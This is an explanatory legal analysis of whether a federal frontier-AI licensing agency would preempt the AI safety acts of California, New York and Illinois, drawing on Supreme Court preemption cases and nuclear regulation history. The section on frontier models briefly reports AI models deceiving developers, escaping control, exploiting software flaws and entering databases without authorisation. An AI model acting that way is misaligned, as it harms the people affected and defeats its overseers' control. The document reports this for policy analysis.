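# Would a federal frontier AI licensing agency displace state AI safety laws, as the Atomic Energy Commission displaced state nuclear safety laws?

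## Preemption, frontier AI and the state laws at stake

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the U.S. Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. States can pass safety laws without permission from Congress because they have a general power to protect health and safety, which they use to regulate things as varied as lifts and restaurant kitchens. But where the Constitution lets Congress act, as it does on interstate commerce, Congress can also decide how far states may regulate the same subject.

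In 2025 and 2026 California, New York and Illinois enacted catastrophic-risk laws, which target mass casualties or very large damage from AI. Since 2023 members of Congress have proposed federal bodies to oversee the same AI systems, some with the power to grant or refuse licences. People cite nuclear power as the precedent, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors and the states lost the power to regulate nuclear safety.

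### How a state law falls

A hypothetical state law requires the developer of a powerful AI model to hire an outside laboratory to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and then to wait thirty days before releasing the model.

Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognise, because a court has a text to apply. If Congress wrote into a statute that no state may enforce a law on the testing of AI models, the laboratory requirement would be preempted. Whether the thirty-day wait also counts as a law "on testing" is less obvious, and most litigation over express clauses is about wording of this sort.

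Conflict preemption needs no such clause. Suppose a federal statute allows only government staff to run biological-weapons tests on AI models. A developer would break federal law by hiring the outside laboratory and state law by not hiring it, so the state requirement would be preempted. A court can also find a conflict when a developer could obey both laws. Suppose Congress sets up a federal programme to release new models quickly to hospitals and power companies so that they can repair security flaws. A developer could still wait the thirty days without breaking any federal rule, but the wait would obstruct what Congress was trying to do, and a court could strike down the waiting requirement on that ground. In both cases, the state loses only the part of its law that conflicts.

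Field preemption goes much further. It invalidates a state law when a court concludes that Congress took over the whole subject, called the occupied field, and left the states no room to regulate it. It applies where Congress has written no clause about state law, even if a developer could easily comply with both the federal and the state rules. Even a state law identical to the federal rule would be invalid if it lay inside the field.

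Congress can also expressly protect state law. A savings clause preserves some or all of it, and a federal floor sets a national minimum while letting states be stricter. When Congress specifies in the statute whether state law survives, judges have much less to infer.

### Frontier models

The three state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California act, gives the definition all three share: a model trained on broad data, designed for general use, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total, the training compute, includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The number has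 a federal origin. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI used the same threshold, while the European Union applies its stricter duties from 10^25.

Legislators single these models out partly because of the harm they fear from them. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the California law, that models have already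 exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

The other reason for a compute threshold is that it spares start-ups and universities, since only a handful of rich companies can pay for training on this scale. The California legislature stated that aim in its findings. It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

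### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, and the other two states built on it. It defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

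The act places most of its duties on large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million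 per violation, but only from large developers.

SB 53 sets no tests or limits of its own, which matters as much for preemption as what it does require. The company chooses them, and the state penalises it for breaking its commitments. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". Moses (2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

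The incident duty is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could easily fall outside the duty. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

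Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then agreed to replace its text with one close to California's. The replacement bill shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million (New York State Senate, 2026). It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including rules that call for further reporting, so New York can add requirements without a new statute.

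The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. It adopts most of the California text and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its obligations, which include following its own framework. The company must publish the report, with redactions. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the signing for Capitol News Illinois, described the audit requirement as the first in the nation.

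| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; replacement text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
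| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on file before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In early December 2026, only the California act is in force. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gives the date it was signed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) gives the date it took effect. New York's act takes effect within the month, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier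 AI Safety Law* (2026), only its filing and whistleblower duties begin then, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The California, New York and Illinois acts affect AI developers nationwide. Lawmakers cited by Dougherty say the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, and developers do not train a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. A court ruling that federal law displaces these acts would therefore change what the leading companies have to do throughout the country.

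### Licences and lighter duties

People in this debate use "licensing" loosely, for almost any rule that involves the government before a model is released. In the strict sense, a licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. The authority examines an application and can refuse. For example, a restaurant needs a licence if it cannot open until an inspector approves the kitchen, but if it only has to send the city its address, that is registration.

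The New York act creates a registration requirement that is easy to mistake for licensing. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the Illinois act has nearly the same sentence. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and the company also pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. Neither act lets officials reject a truthful and complete statement because the model looks dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share, so a full year without a statement would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

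Reporting duties are even lighter, since the company only has to tell an authority what it has done or what has gone wrong. Testing duties require somebody to examine the model, but the developer can release it whatever the result unless the law also gives the examiner or the government a veto. The Illinois audit is less like licensing than testing is, because the auditor checks whether the company met its obligations and does not certify that the model is safe.

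An emergency-stop rule can either require the developer to keep a working off switch or let an official order a shutdown. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an off switch for the most powerful models. Even a power to order shutdowns differs from a licence, because the developer may start without permission and the government has to find a reason to intervene. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification, so California may yet add such duties.

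A bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives would create a federal licensing system for the auditors who check AI developers. The word "licensed" could mislead readers here, because AI models would not need a licence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

Licensing supports a stronger argument for preemption than registration does. When an agency licenses a model, it decides that the model may go ahead on certain conditions, and a state that demands more is arguably second-guessing that decision. An agency that only keeps a register has made no such decision for a state to contradict.

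### If Congress said nothing about state law

If Congress required developers to get a federal agency's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, and the statute contained neither an express preemption clause nor a savings clause, would SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 survive? Congress has enacted no such statute as of early December 2026, so any answer is a prediction based on decided cases and the wording of bills.

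Assuming the federal statute does not expressly preempt state law, conflict preemption would probably have limited effect, because a developer could easily comply with both the state laws and a federal licence. A licensed developer can still publish a framework, report an incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor. If the federal agency required a test result to be kept secret, the developer could redact it from published documents, because all three acts allow redactions to comply with federal law. The California act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A company could still argue that several sets of state reports obstruct a purpose of Congress, such as keeping sensitive findings in one place, but it would need to show that Congress had that purpose.

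The drafters of the state laws plainly expected federal rules. Officials in California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent, although New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets federal compliance count as compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. These provisions make it workable for state and federal rules to coexist, but they cannot guarantee it, because preemption depends on what Congress intended. California's act also includes a clause saying it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but this does not settle whether the act is preempted, and the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect anyway.

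That leaves field preemption, which can displace a state law even when developers could easily obey it. California and Illinois each used a single sentence to exclude local governments from this subject. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 declares the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. The federal statute imagined here has no such sentence, so a judge would have to decide whether the rest of the scheme implies that states are excluded.

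The judge would also have to decide how broadly to define the field. If it is "the safety of frontier models", the requirements for frameworks, incident reports and audits could all be preempted. If it is only "permission to train or release a frontier model", most of the three acts could stand, and the New York and Illinois rule against operating without a statement on file would be the most likely to be preempted. The whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois might survive even under the broader definition, since a court could treat them as employment law.

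## How courts decide that Congress has occupied a field

A judge choosing between those definitions would have no AI case to follow. Lawyers would have to argue from the cases in which the Supreme Court developed field preemption, which concerned foreigners' identity cards, grain warehouses, natural gas prices and stolen Social Security numbers. The justices have stated the tests so loosely that both sides can usually quote them. The facts of the cases are more helpful because they show which state rules the Court found preempted and how much that depended on the wording of the federal statute.

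### Identity cards in Pennsylvania

In 1939 Pennsylvania required aliens (non-citizens) aged 18 or over, with some exceptions, to register with the state each year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card. Police could demand the card at any time, and aliens had to show it to register a car or get a driving licence. The following year Congress passed the Alien Registration Act, which required aliens aged 14 or over to register once and give their fingerprints. The act did not make them carry a card, it restricted access to the records, and it punished only those who wilfully failed to register. It did not mention state registration laws, and an alien could easily obey both the state and federal laws.

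The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless struck down the Pennsylvania law in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Congress had enacted a complete scheme, which states could not "curtail or complement" with their own regulations. He gave heavy weight to foreign affairs, noting that countries had quarrelled, sometimes to the point of war, over the treatment of each other's citizens, and that the United States had promised fair treatment in many treaties.

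Black also reviewed the history of the federal act. For years members of Congress had introduced bills for annual registration and compulsory cards, and opponents had attacked the bills as a threat to personal liberty. The 1940 act was a compromise that left out many of the features people objected to most, including several that Pennsylvania's law contained.

In *Hines*, Justice Black listed ten expressions that the Court had used in earlier cases, including "occupying the field", and wrote that none was an infallible test. He then asked whether Pennsylvania's law stood as an obstacle to the full purposes of Congress, the question courts now ask in conflict preemption cases. Later justices have nevertheless classed *Hines* as a field preemption case. The two doctrines have overlapped from the start, and a developer challenging a state AI law would surely plead both.

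*Hines* would only partly help that developer. Black stressed foreign relations and personal freedom, and he expressly distinguished alien registration from state laws on food can labels. A duty to publish a safety framework looks much more like a labeling requirement. The developer's best reply would be that frontier models matter to national security, so the federal interest in them is also unusually strong.

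Three justices dissented. Justice Harlan Stone objected to talk of occupied fields, writing that "Every Act of Congress occupies some field, but we must know the boundaries". He pointed out that about nineteen states had statutes or ordinances on alien registration, and that Congress must have known about them but had written nothing to repeal them. He thought obeying both governments was no harder than filing a state and a federal income tax return. His argument did not persuade the majority, but one could make it again for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, since all three are well-known state acts that Congress would be aware of when it legislated.

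### A federal licence for grain warehouses

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), a case about federal licences, is the leading statement of the test. Under the United States Warehouse Act of 1916, grain warehouse owners could choose to get a licence from the Secretary of Agriculture, and those who did not stayed under state regulation. In 1944 a grain dealer, the Rice partnership, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that several federally licensed warehouses were overcharging, favouring some customers and storing the public's grain in old wooden buildings that were expensive to insure. The owners replied that Illinois no longer had authority over these matters.

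Justice William O. Douglas began with what lawyers now call the presumption against preemption. States had regulated grain warehouses for generations under their police powers, the general power over health and safety. Douglas wrote that a court should assume Congress left those powers alone unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

He then described how a court might recognise that purpose. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that a court can reasonably infer that Congress left no room for the states to add to it. Or the federal interest in a subject may be so dominant that a court will assume Congress meant to exclude state law, a point for which Douglas cited *Hines*. He also mentioned other signs, such as the character of the obligations that Congress imposed, but the first two are the ones courts have kept quoting, including the Supreme Court in *PG&E*,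 its 1983 decision on nuclear power.

Neither of them decided *Rice*, which depended on a 1931 amendment to the Warehouse Act. The original Act gave way to state law. Banks disliked this because they lent money against warehouse receipts and had to follow the laws of 48 states to know what a receipt was worth. Congress responded by making the Secretary's authority "exclusive with respect to all persons securing a license". It also dropped a rule that licensed owners post a bond to guarantee their obligations under state law. A Senate committee explained that a licensed owner could now operate "without regard to State acts".

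Douglas conceded that if Congress had merely deleted the old deference to state law, Illinois would have had "a strong case" for keeping state rules in place unless they conflicted with federal ones. But Congress had also written "exclusive" into the statute and explained why in committee reports, which persuaded him otherwise.

The Court then asked whether the federal act regulated the subject of each complaint "in any way". If it did, the Illinois rule was displaced, even where the federal rule was weaker and the two did not conflict. Under this test, Illinois lost authority over nine matters and kept it over three. The table lists four of the nine and all three that Illinois kept.

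| Matter | Illinois rule | Federal rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage rates | Commission could set reasonable rates | Secretary could not set rates, but could revoke a licence over exorbitant ones | State rule fell |
| Owners dealing in grain while storing the public's | Forbidden | Owners had to disclose their interest on the receipt | State rule fell |
| Unsafe or inadequate buildings | Commission could order repairs and additions | Secretary decided whether a warehouse was suitable | State rule fell |
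| Permission to operate | State licence | Federal licence | State rule fell |
| Contracts with affiliated companies | Commission had to approve them first | None | State rule survived |
| Contracts and leases with other utilities | Commission had to approve them first | None | State rule survived |
| Securities payable after more than twelve months | Commission had to approve them first | None | State rule survived |

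A federal disclosure duty displaced a state ban. Illinois's rules on contracts and securities survived because Congress had not legislated on those matters and the Secretary had never tried to regulate them. The warehouse owners warned that Illinois might refuse to approve borrowing for an extension that the Secretary had demanded. Douglas answered that the Court could deal with that conflict if it arose.

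Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice Wiley Rutledge, thought the majority had read too much even into the word "exclusive." In his view, Congress might have meant only to keep the states from doing what the Secretary could do, which would have left harmless state rules in force. Frankfurter also objected that the Court was halting the Illinois proceedings before anyone knew what Illinois would require.

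*Rice* is therefore a weaker precedent for an AI agency than its most quoted passage, which people cite for the idea that thorough federal licensing implies the exclusion of the states. The statute in *Rice* explicitly made federal authority exclusive, and Douglas came close to saying that he would have ruled for Illinois otherwise. An AI licensing statute that did not mention state law would look more like the version of the Warehouse Act on which he thought the states had a strong case. If Congress did make the agency's authority exclusive, then under the matter-by-matter method even light federal review of safety frameworks would displace the state duties on frameworks.

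It is less clear how much the presumption against preemption would help the three state acts. Douglas tied it to subjects that "the States have traditionally occupied". States have long protected people from dangerous products and practices, but none had a statute like SB 53 in force before 2026. A state attorney general would call the subject public safety and a developer would call it frontier models, and neither would be obviously wrong.

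### Registration and work in Arizona

In 2010 Arizona passed S.B. 1070, a law meant to drive out people living in the state without permission. The federal government sued to block four of its provisions. The Supreme Court decided the case by a vote of five to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The case is unusually instructive because the Court ruled differently on different provisions, and for different reasons.

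Section 3 of the Arizona law made it a state crime to break the federal rules on completing and carrying alien registration documents. Arizona had added no requirements of its own, and argued that copying federal law did not interfere with it. In *Arizona v. United States*, Justice Kennedy rejected that argument because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration, as it had in *Hines*, by setting out who must register, what information they must give and what penalty they faced. He wrote that in such a field "even complementary state regulation is impermissible".

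Kennedy also pointed to practical conflicts that, in his view, showed why Congress might want to keep states out of a field. If section 3 stood, Arizona could prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute. Arizona had also ruled out probation, which federal law allowed.

Therefore, if Congress occupied the field as completely as it did alien registration, the provisions that let California and New York defer to a federal incident-reporting rule would not save their acts from preemption. Those provisions might still help against a claim that the acts conflict with federal law.

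Another provision, section 5(C), made it a crime for an alien to take or seek a job without permission to work, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $2,500 fine. The Court struck it down too, but Kennedy did not hold that Congress had occupied the field of unauthorised employment. In 1976, in *De Canas v. Bica*, the Court had upheld a California law against employing such workers, when Congress had shown only what the Court called "a peripheral concern" with the subject. Ten years later Congress passed the Immigration Reform and Control Act, which Kennedy called a comprehensive framework. The Act punishes employers who knowingly hire people without permission to work, and its express preemption clause bars most state penalties on employers but does not mention state penalties on workers.

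Section 5(C) failed because Congress had already decided against criminal penalties for those workers. A commission on immigration policy had advised that such penalties would be "unnecessary and unworkable", and when members of Congress proposed them anyway, Congress rejected them. Kennedy concluded that a state crime would upset the balance Congress had struck, which made this a case of obstacle preemption, a form of conflict preemption.

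That reasoning could threaten state AI laws even if no court found that Congress had occupied the field. Suppose Congress debated a yearly outside audit for AI developers, rejected it as too burdensome, and then passed a licensing statute without one. A developer could argue that the Illinois audit requirement obstructs Congress's deliberate decision. But the developer would need a record like the one Kennedy relied on. He quoted an earlier ruling that preemption follows "not from federal inaction alone, but from inaction joined with action", so if Congress never considered audits, its statute would not preempt state audit requirements in this way.

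The majority also struck down section 6, which let state police arrest someone without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe the person had committed a deportable offense. That was more power than Congress had given even trained federal officers. But section 2(B), which told police to check the immigration status of some of the people they stopped, survived the lawsuit. Congress had encouraged states to share information with immigration officials, and no state court had yet decided what the provision required.

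Despite its size, the 1986 act did not occupy a field, because Kennedy looked at what Congress had decided on each subject rather than how much it had regulated. He considered registration and employment separately, although both belong to immigration law. A judge following him would not treat "AI" as a single subject, and would probably not treat "AI safety" as one either without some reason in the statute.

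### Who the state was aiming at

Natural gas posed a harder problem because the disputed conduct affected both the federally regulated and state-regulated parts of the industry. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate pipelines and wholesale prices, while states regulate production and retail sales. In the early 2000s, gas traders reported false information to the private indices that buyers and sellers used to set prices. Some invented trades, and others reported sham trades in which two parties sold gas back and forth. FERC found that the manipulation had helped push both wholesale and retail prices to extraordinary levels.

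Manufacturers, hospitals and other institutions that had bought gas directly from pipelines sued them under the antitrust laws of states such as Kansas, Missouri and Wisconsin. The pipelines replied that federal law occupied the field of wholesale gas, as the Court had previously held, and that FERC had already banned the conduct at issue.

In *ONEOK, Inc. v. Learjet, Inc.* (2015), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let state antitrust suits against gas companies go ahead. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for most of them, held that a court must consider "the target at which the state law aims". The suits concerned retail prices, which Congress had left to the states. Antitrust law also applies to every business, so the states were not singling out gas companies for regulation. Breyer imagined FERC refusing to let pipelines recover certain costs because they had failed to recycle. He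 thought the states would surely still be free to pass recycling laws, even if those laws raised the price of gas.

The Court had made the same distinction in earlier cases. It had struck down a state rule that required pipeline companies to get approval before issuing long-term securities, because the state was trying to control the companies' rates and facilities. It had upheld a Kansas rule on the timing of gas production, although it also affected wholesale prices, because the rule was meant to protect producers' rights.

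Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, called this a "make-it-up-as-you-go-along approach". He argued that Congress had given FERC power over certain practices regardless of their effects, and that it made no sense to let a state regulate the same practice by announcing a different aim. Scalia relied on the old question from *Rice*, whether federal law regulates the matter "in any way". Breyer replied that the Court could not have meant those words as an absolute test in gas cases. Breyer had the stronger argument about the statute, since Congress had explicitly reserved part of the industry to the states. But Scalia's worry about predictability is fair, because a company reading *Oneok* cannot easily tell in advance which state laws a judge will think are aimed at it.

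*Oneok* suggests that state laws on fraud, negligence or unfair competition would survive a federal AI licensing scheme unless they conflicted with it, because they apply to everyone. That reasoning would not protect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because their sponsors wrote them only for frontier developers. If the occupied field were the safety of frontier models, these acts would be aimed directly at it.

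### Stolen Social Security numbers in Kansas

The Court defined a field most narrowly in a case about three men who used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs in Kansas. Ramiro Garcia, Donaldo Morales and Guadalupe Ochoa-Lara had no permission to work in the United States. Each put a false number on his tax-withholding forms and on the I-9, the federal form that employers use to check a worker's right to work. The 1986 immigration act forbids anyone to use the I-9, or information "contained in" it, except to enforce certain federal laws. Kansas therefore dropped the charges based on the I-9s and prosecuted the men for identity theft and false information on the tax forms.

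The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the convictions. It reasoned that federal law expressly barred the state from using the numbers because they also appeared on the I-9s. One judge preferred to rule instead that Congress had occupied the field of false documents used by unauthorised aliens seeking work.

The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the convictions in 2020. No justice accepted the express preemption argument, but the justices split five to four on implied preemption. Roberts, Thomas, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joined Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020).

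In *Kansas v. Garcia*, Alito wrote that the Court had found occupied fields only "in rare cases", and that any such finding must rest on a statute's text and structure. He also said a court must identify the field before asking whether Congress has occupied it. The defendants offered two definitions of the field. The narrower was fraud on the federal system for verifying that people may work, and Alito held that tax forms are not part of that system. The broader was anything "relating to" the system. He held that tax forms fell outside this too, because they exist to collect taxes, and a false number on one causes harm unrelated to immigration, such as corrupting the records that determine someone's disability or retirement benefits. The Kansas laws also applied to both citizens and aliens.

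Breyer dissented, joined by Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. He thought Kansas had prosecuted the men for lying to get work, which "fell squarely within the field" that Congress had taken over. The law firm Jackson Lewis quotes his warning that the majority had opened a "colossal loophole". Nearly everyone who starts a job fills in tax forms, so a state could police unauthorised work by charging people over those forms instead of the federal work-authorisation form.

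That objection has force, and it shows that the result depends heavily on how a court describes the field. Alito and Breyer worked from the same statute and precedents, but Alito defined the field by the purpose of the federal system and Breyer by what the defendants were trying to do. A state that wanted to keep its AI law after *Garcia* would follow Alito's approach and argue that a federal licence exists to decide whether a model may go ahead, while reporting incidents to a state emergency office serves to prepare the state to respond.

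### Statutes and enforcement priorities

In *Garcia*, the Supreme Court also rejected the argument, made by the Kansas judge who favoured implied preemption, that the prosecutions usurped federal officials' discretion over whom to charge. Alito had attacked that idea years earlier, when the Obama administration used it against Arizona's immigration-status checks. A press report posted by the law firm Foster Global (2012) quotes him calling the argument "quite remarkable", because the administration was relying on an agency's current enforcement priorities and not on a conflict with a federal statute or regulation.

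In *Garcia*, Alito wrote for a majority that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and that the possibility of a state prosecution upsetting federal officers' preferences is not enough. This is hard to reconcile with parts of Kennedy's opinion in *Arizona*, which gave weight to federal discretion. Most likely, Kennedy was describing discretion that Congress had built into the registration and deportation statutes.

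So a president or an agency head who wanted lighter rules for AI could not displace SB 53 merely by saying so, and a licensing agency could not displace it by deciding to overlook certain violations. A formal regulation issued under powers that Congress had granted could displace it, as Alito acknowledged in 2012.

### Has the test become stricter?

The stated test for field preemption has barely changed. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), Justice Kennedy quoted *Rice*'s sentences on pervasive regulation and dominant federal interest, along with the presumption against preemption, and then applied *Hines* in full. The Court has not overruled either case.

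The Court has become more reluctant to find that Congress has occupied a field. In 1947, it was enough that a federal act with an exclusivity clause regulated a matter "in any way". In *Oneok* (2015), a majority declined to apply those words literally, even to an industry where the Court had long recognised an occupied field. In *Garcia* (2020), the majority called such fields rare and required support in the statute's text. Both cases, however, concerned state laws that applied to everyone, so they are limited evidence of how the Court would treat a state statute written specifically for the companies that a federal agency licenses.

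Some justices would uphold more state laws. Thomas (2012), in *Arizona v. United States*, would have upheld all four provisions, including the one that copied the federal registration rules. He reasoned that a full set of federal standards shows only that the federal scheme could work by itself, not that Congress wanted to keep the states out, and he found nothing in the text showing that Congress wanted this. He also objects to courts striking down state laws for obstructing the "purposes and objectives" of Congress. He argues that this invites judges to speculate about purposes that Congress never enacted, although the Supremacy Clause makes only enacted law supreme.

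Thomas repeated the point in *Oneok*, where he doubted the legitimacy of the Court's natural gas precedents but followed them because nobody had asked the Court to overrule them. The UNC School of Government notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined Thomas's separate opinion in *Garcia*, and that both justices also joined Alito's opinion in full.

Two votes are not a majority, and the justices do not divide neatly by party or temperament. Roberts joined the narrow reading of the field in *Garcia*, but in *Oneok* he had joined Scalia's broad reading, which would have barred the state suits. Breyer read the field broadly in *Garcia* and narrowly in *Oneok*. A justice's vote seems to depend at least as much on the particular statute as on any general view of preemption, so Congress has reason to say whether it is displacing state law rather than leave courts to infer it.

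The lower courts that would hear the first challenge to a state AI law would still have to apply *Rice* and *Arizona*, despite Thomas's doubts. A developer could therefore still win without an express preemption clause. But it would have to define the field precisely and point to provisions in the licensing statute that show Congress meant to reserve that field for the federal government. Showing only that the statute is long and its subject important would probably not be enough.

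## What made nuclear safety an occupied field

Nuclear companies have found it easier than most companies to show that Congress reserved a field for federal regulation. The Atomic Energy Act has no general clause forbidding state nuclear safety laws, yet courts have treated nuclear safety as a federal field for more than fifty years. They inferred this from how Congress divided authority in the statute and from the industry's unusual history, in which the federal government owned the whole industry before allowing others to enter it.

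### From federal monopoly to private reactors

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project from the army. The AEC owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly all the plants that produced them. Power companies could not legally own reactors. The states therefore had no private nuclear industry to regulate and never developed a body of reactor safety law like Illinois's rules for grain warehouses.

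In 1954 Congress decided that private companies should help develop nuclear power, and it replaced the 1946 statute with the Atomic Energy Act that is still in force. Companies could now build and own reactors if the AEC licensed them. The government kept its monopoly on owning reactor fuel, which it supplied to the companies, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Consolidated Edison, an early licensee, received its operating licence for the first reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, in 1962.

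The AEC had to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate it. In 1975 a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, attribute its creation to safety worries, which grew after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. They treat nuclear power as a case where Congress centralised regulation because few states could assemble the necessary experts. They also warn that Congress rarely displaces state law across an entire policy area.

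By the late 1950s, hospitals, universities and factories were using radioactive materials under AEC licences, and several states had written radiation codes of their own. Nobody was sure how far those codes applied to materials the AEC already licensed. Congress responded in 1959 by adding section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the federal regulator transfer some of its authority to a state by agreement. Most states have since signed such agreements.

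### What Congress put in the statute

The Act sets up licensing in the strict sense. Section 101 prohibits anyone from building, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a reactor without a licence from the Commission. Under section 185, a company originally needed a permit to build a plant and then a separate licence to run it.

Congress also required federal authorisation, with some exceptions, to possess or transfer nuclear materials. Section 57 covers "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Section 62 covers "source material", which is mostly uranium and thorium, and section 81 covers "byproduct material", such as the substances that become radioactive inside a reactor. Federal control of uranium begins when a miner removes the ore from the ground and continues through the disposal of the waste.

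One agency sets the safety standards. Section 161(b) lets the Commission make whatever rules it considers necessary to protect health or to minimise danger to life and property. Under section 182, an applicant must supply enough technical detail for the Commission to find that the plant will adequately protect the public. The AEC used these powers to set numerical limits on radiation doses and releases, so a state that later set its own limits was regulating something that already had a federal limit. The agency also supervises plants after licensing them. The Justice Department says the NRC's regulations cover renewing, amending and terminating licences as well as issuing them, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility.

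National security concerns appear throughout the statute. Under section 103, the Commission may not license a reactor to a company that foreigners own or control. Sections 141 to 146 restrict information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that such information is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no access to secret files. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from interviews and public sources. Rules this severe are good evidence of the dominant federal interest that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Rice*. They have less to do with power plants, because a state can limit a plant's radioactive releases without revealing information about nuclear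 weapons.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which became section 170, dealt with compensation for accidents. An AEC study that year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, far more than private insurers would cover. Congress required the operators of large reactors to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. But Congress left it mostly to state law whether an injured person had a claim, so a court could treat Price-Anderson as evidence that Congress expected state damages law to survive.

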